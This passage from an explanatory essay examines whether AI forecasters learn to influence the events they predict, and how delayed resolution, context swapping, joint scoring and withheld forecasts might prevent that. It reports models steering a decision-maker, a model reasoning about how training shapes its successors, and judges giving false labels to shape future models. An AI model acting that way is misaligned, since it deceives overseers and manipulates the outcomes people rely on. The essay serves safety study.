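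Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves agents between copies of the environment so that a different agent collects the benefit of each cooperative move. In the prisoner's dilemma, this brought cooperation close to its usual level in most settings, although small populations with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work for the recommenders. A forecasting developer could try something similar by scoring each model on banks that only other models had published forecasts about.

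The benefit of cooperating always arrived one step later, so these experiments do not test long delays. The results for selection intervals still give the safeguard some support. Frequent selection and large populations produced the most cooperation, whereas a developer who needs two years to build up a track record will rarely select between models and will probably have only a handful to choose from.

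### A predictor that steers decisions

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) trained models that influenced outcomes more directly. A simulated decision-maker had eight possible actions, each with its own probabilities for eight outcomes. The model predicted what would happen after each action, and the decision-maker favoured the actions that looked best. Because the model's score depended on its prediction for the chosen action, it could score well by making hard-to-predict actions look unattractive.

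The models learned to steer the decision-maker. Their predictions for the chosen action became very accurate, while their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving earlier, and at a lower level, than with models that had no incentive to steer. Hudson found that the influence compounded during training. The worse a model's prediction for an action was, the more the model gained by keeping the decision-maker away from that action, and the less it gained by correcting the prediction.

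Hudson's solution is to score two competing predictors on how much better each does than the other. An outcome that is easier to predict helps both equally, so neither gains by steering toward it. Hudson proves that this removes the incentive to influence the choice of action, and models trained this way did not learn to steer. The proof covers a decision-maker who asks about each option before choosing one, which differs from thousands of depositors reading a newspaper.

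These experiments had no resolution delay. The program calculated the decision and the outcome probabilities within the same training step, and the update included exactly how a small change in the prediction would alter the decision, which nobody can calculate for real depositors. The experiments show that a model can learn to influence outcomes when feedback is immediate and precise, but not how much it would still learn to do so if the outcome took a year to arrive.

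No published experiment appears to have varied the resolution delay and measured how much a model learned to influence outcomes. The prisoner's dilemma would be easy to adapt by making the benefit of cooperation arrive 10 or 100 steps later. A method that adds up recent rewards would presumably have to count enough steps to include the benefit. Delay might be less effective at removing the correlation, since an agent that behaves consistently would still be receiving the benefits of what it did 100 steps ago. The experiment would also have to keep the size of the benefit fixed, to separate the effect of delay from the effect of dilution.

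### Time to notice

A long delay helps in the bank example because depositors withdraw their money within weeks, but the score doesn't arrive until month eleven. A developer who saw newspapers quoting the forecast and deposits falling could remove the forecast from the training data before any update used it. They could also read the model's stored reasoning for signs that it expected to cause a run. With FutureWorld's schedule, they would have about a day to do this.

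However, the forecast still influences events in the meantime, and removing it from the training data does not bring the deposits back. A system that publishes ten one-year forecasts a day will publish 3,650 before the first deadline passes. If it had already learned to raise alarms from shorter questions, all 3,650 forecasts could reflect that habit.

The clearest evidence of harm arrives as late as the reward. By the time a developer has enough outcomes to show that published forecasts raise the failure rate, those outcomes are also available for training. Earlier warnings have to come from signs such as withdrawals, which could also mean that depositors have learned of real losses.

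Even the outcomes may not look suspicious. In the invented newspaper example, forecasts of 100% produce runs 94.6% of the time, so a reviewer would see a slightly overconfident forecaster with an excellent score.

Sometimes influence shows up as an obvious error, which people can catch sooner if the delay is short. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. No prediction can be accurate, because any prediction above 70% leads to care that lowers the risk to 20%, and any other prediction leaves the risk at 90%. The best-scoring prediction is exactly 70%, so these patients don't get the extra care. Its expected Brier score is 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any prediction that would have triggered the care. A hospital that compared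 the 70% predictions with the 90% death rate would see the problem after a few dozen patients. If the results took a year to come in, patients would go without the extra care for that year.

A developer who notices that a model has learned to influence decisions still has to train the habit out. In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer decisions and removed the part of the update that rewarded steering, which is roughly what switching to historical data would do. The steering declined, but faster and further when the models had to compete, so stopping the reward may leave some of the habit in place.

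### Pressure to stop waiting

Developers also have commercial reasons not to wait. Carlsmith considers a company that wants a model to maximise the company's profit over the next year. It could let the model act, wait a year and reward it according to the profit, but it doesn't have time to do this repeatedly. It may instead reward short-term behaviour that looks likely to produce the profit.

The model might then learn to satisfy whoever makes the assessment. The assessment is also likely to miss things. In Carlsmith's example, an assessor can see that the company will probably be successful in three years, but not whether it will harm other people along the way. A reward based on what happened could take that harm into account.

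Early rewards play the same role for a forecaster, and they can reinforce a forecast within a week for moving deposits or a market price. Better assessments would not necessarily solve this. Carlsmith notes that if a supervisor could predict an action's consequences perfectly, the updates would be the same as if training had waited for them. In the bank example, if a supervisor correctly foresaw that an alarming forecast would cause a run and scored the forecast against that run, the supervisor would reward the influence on day 0.

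Developers' choices so far are more reassuring. Most of them avoid the wait by using backtests, which can't reward a model for influencing the events it is scored on. Training on backtests has also produced strong forecasters. The 32-billion-parameter model that Turtel and colleagues trained outperformed a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. Afifi and colleagues trained a model that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, and it beat all four leading commercial models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5. A company that doesn't want to wait for outcomes can therefore build a competitive forecaster without rewarding influence.

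A company whose published forecasts already have a large audience may be more tempted to train on their outcomes. It will be collecting those outcomes anyway to advertise its track record, so training on them would take little extra work. If the outcomes were slow to arrive, the company could switch to training on market prices at any time, so the delay may not protect the model for long.

### Influence that no reward taught

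One response is that developers only need to be careful about credit assignment, because scoring a forecast can't reward influence if nobody looks at the forecast before it resolves. The usual objection is that a sufficiently capable model could work out that forecasts affect events without ever having been rewarded for influence.

Language models can already describe self-fulfilling forecasts because they learn from text that explains bank runs, so knowledge is not much of an obstacle. Their behavior depends on how they choose a forecast. One model might report what it believes, while another reports whatever it expects to score best. In a backtest, both give the same forecast, since the outcome is fixed and the honest forecast has the best expected score. Their forecasts differ once people read them. In the newspaper example, the honest model could settle on 10%, but the score-seeking model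 would publish 100%.

Backtests can't distinguish these two models, and neither can live training if nobody reads the forecasts. Hudson lists this kind of generalisation, from historical data to a setting where predictions have effects, as one way a model could come to influence outcomes even if training doesn't deliberately reward influence. Another way is for the model to search for the prediction with the best expected score. In a similar example from Carlsmith, a model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes might learn the goal of getting as many coins as possible over all time, because both goals can earn the same reward during training.

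This may seem far-fetched, and the evidence for it is indirect. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report a related observation from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. While reading transcripts of routine tests, they noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape later models. For example, it considered that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely in future. Nobody had prompted this, and the tests did not mention training. Their best guess is that it grew out of the model's elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning.

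The finding shows that a current model can take the effects of training into account without being told to. It does not show a model choosing a forecast to change an event, or planning around a reward a year away. The goals GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting were also ones it thought its developers wanted, although Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

OpenAI has described similar reasoning by an internal model during reinforcement learning. In one example, the model considers how training might favour one forecast over another. This is closer to the bank example, but a model can reason about which forecast training will favour without trying to make that forecast come true.

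There is some evidence that expected training can change what a model does. In some of the simulated case studies by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, models mislabelled transcripts to shape what happened later. A forum post, *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, describes an Anthropic test in which Claude judged whether another copy of Claude had complied with an instruction. The researchers told the judge that a truthful "non-compliant" label would make such refusals rarer in future models, and Claude often gave a false label. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, false labels from one version, Opus 4.8, fell by about 96%. However, the judge was told the consequence and did not have to infer it.

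A long delay might make little difference to a forecaster that reasoned about future rewards. Learning by trial and error can't begin until the rewards arrive, but a model that expects a reward can act on that expectation immediately. No one has tested whether any model would do this when making a forecast.

### Withholding forecasts until they resolve

A forecast can still influence events when resolution is delayed, but the reward comes later or is less certain. Keeping the forecast private until the question resolves prevents that influence. Depositors can't react to a forecast they haven't seen, so its score depends on accuracy whether the question takes a day or three years to resolve. This also makes early rewards much safer.

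The drawback grows with the delay. A forecast about tomorrow loses little if the developer holds it back for a day, but a twelve-month forecast is no use to depositors once the year is over. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle is a compromise in which the developer hides a random selection of forecasts and trains only on those. If the developer hid one of every day's ten forecasts, 365 a year would be available for training and 3,285 would reach readers. The published forecasts would still leave out their own effects.

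This compromise also protects better against a model that seeks reward. Such a model gains nothing by influencing the events in its published forecasts, because those forecasts are never scored. With delay alone, it would gain the same reward later. Neither approach would stop a model from influencing events for other reasons.

Withholding forecasts can fail if they leak, or if a published forecast affects the outcome of a hidden one. Suppose a model publishes an alarming forecast about one bank and makes a hidden one about a second. If the published forecast starts a run that spreads to the second bank, the hidden forecast will score well as a result. This resembles the correlation in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent benefited from its own earlier behaviour even though training never credited that behaviour. A developer who selected whole models by their hidden forecasts could favour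 the one that caused the most runs.

The table sets the protective effects of delay beside those of withholding.

| Protective effect | Condition it needs | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Training ends before the outcome arrives | Nobody later scores the stored forecast | Training a successor on old forecasts that scored well, or choosing one by its track record |
| Other events dilute the forecast's effect | The effect does not grow, and the system makes few forecasts | Runs that feed on themselves, influence that acts at once, or a very large number of forecasts |
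| The model gets fewer rounds of learning | Long questions are the only place it could learn the habit | Short questions or early rewards that teach the same habit |
| The developer can remove a forecast before it earns a reward | Someone watches for its effects and has the authority to act | Early rewards, or effects that become visible only in the outcome |
| Withholding prevents the forecast from influencing its outcome | The forecast stays private until the question resolves | Leaks, or published forecasts that affect the same events |
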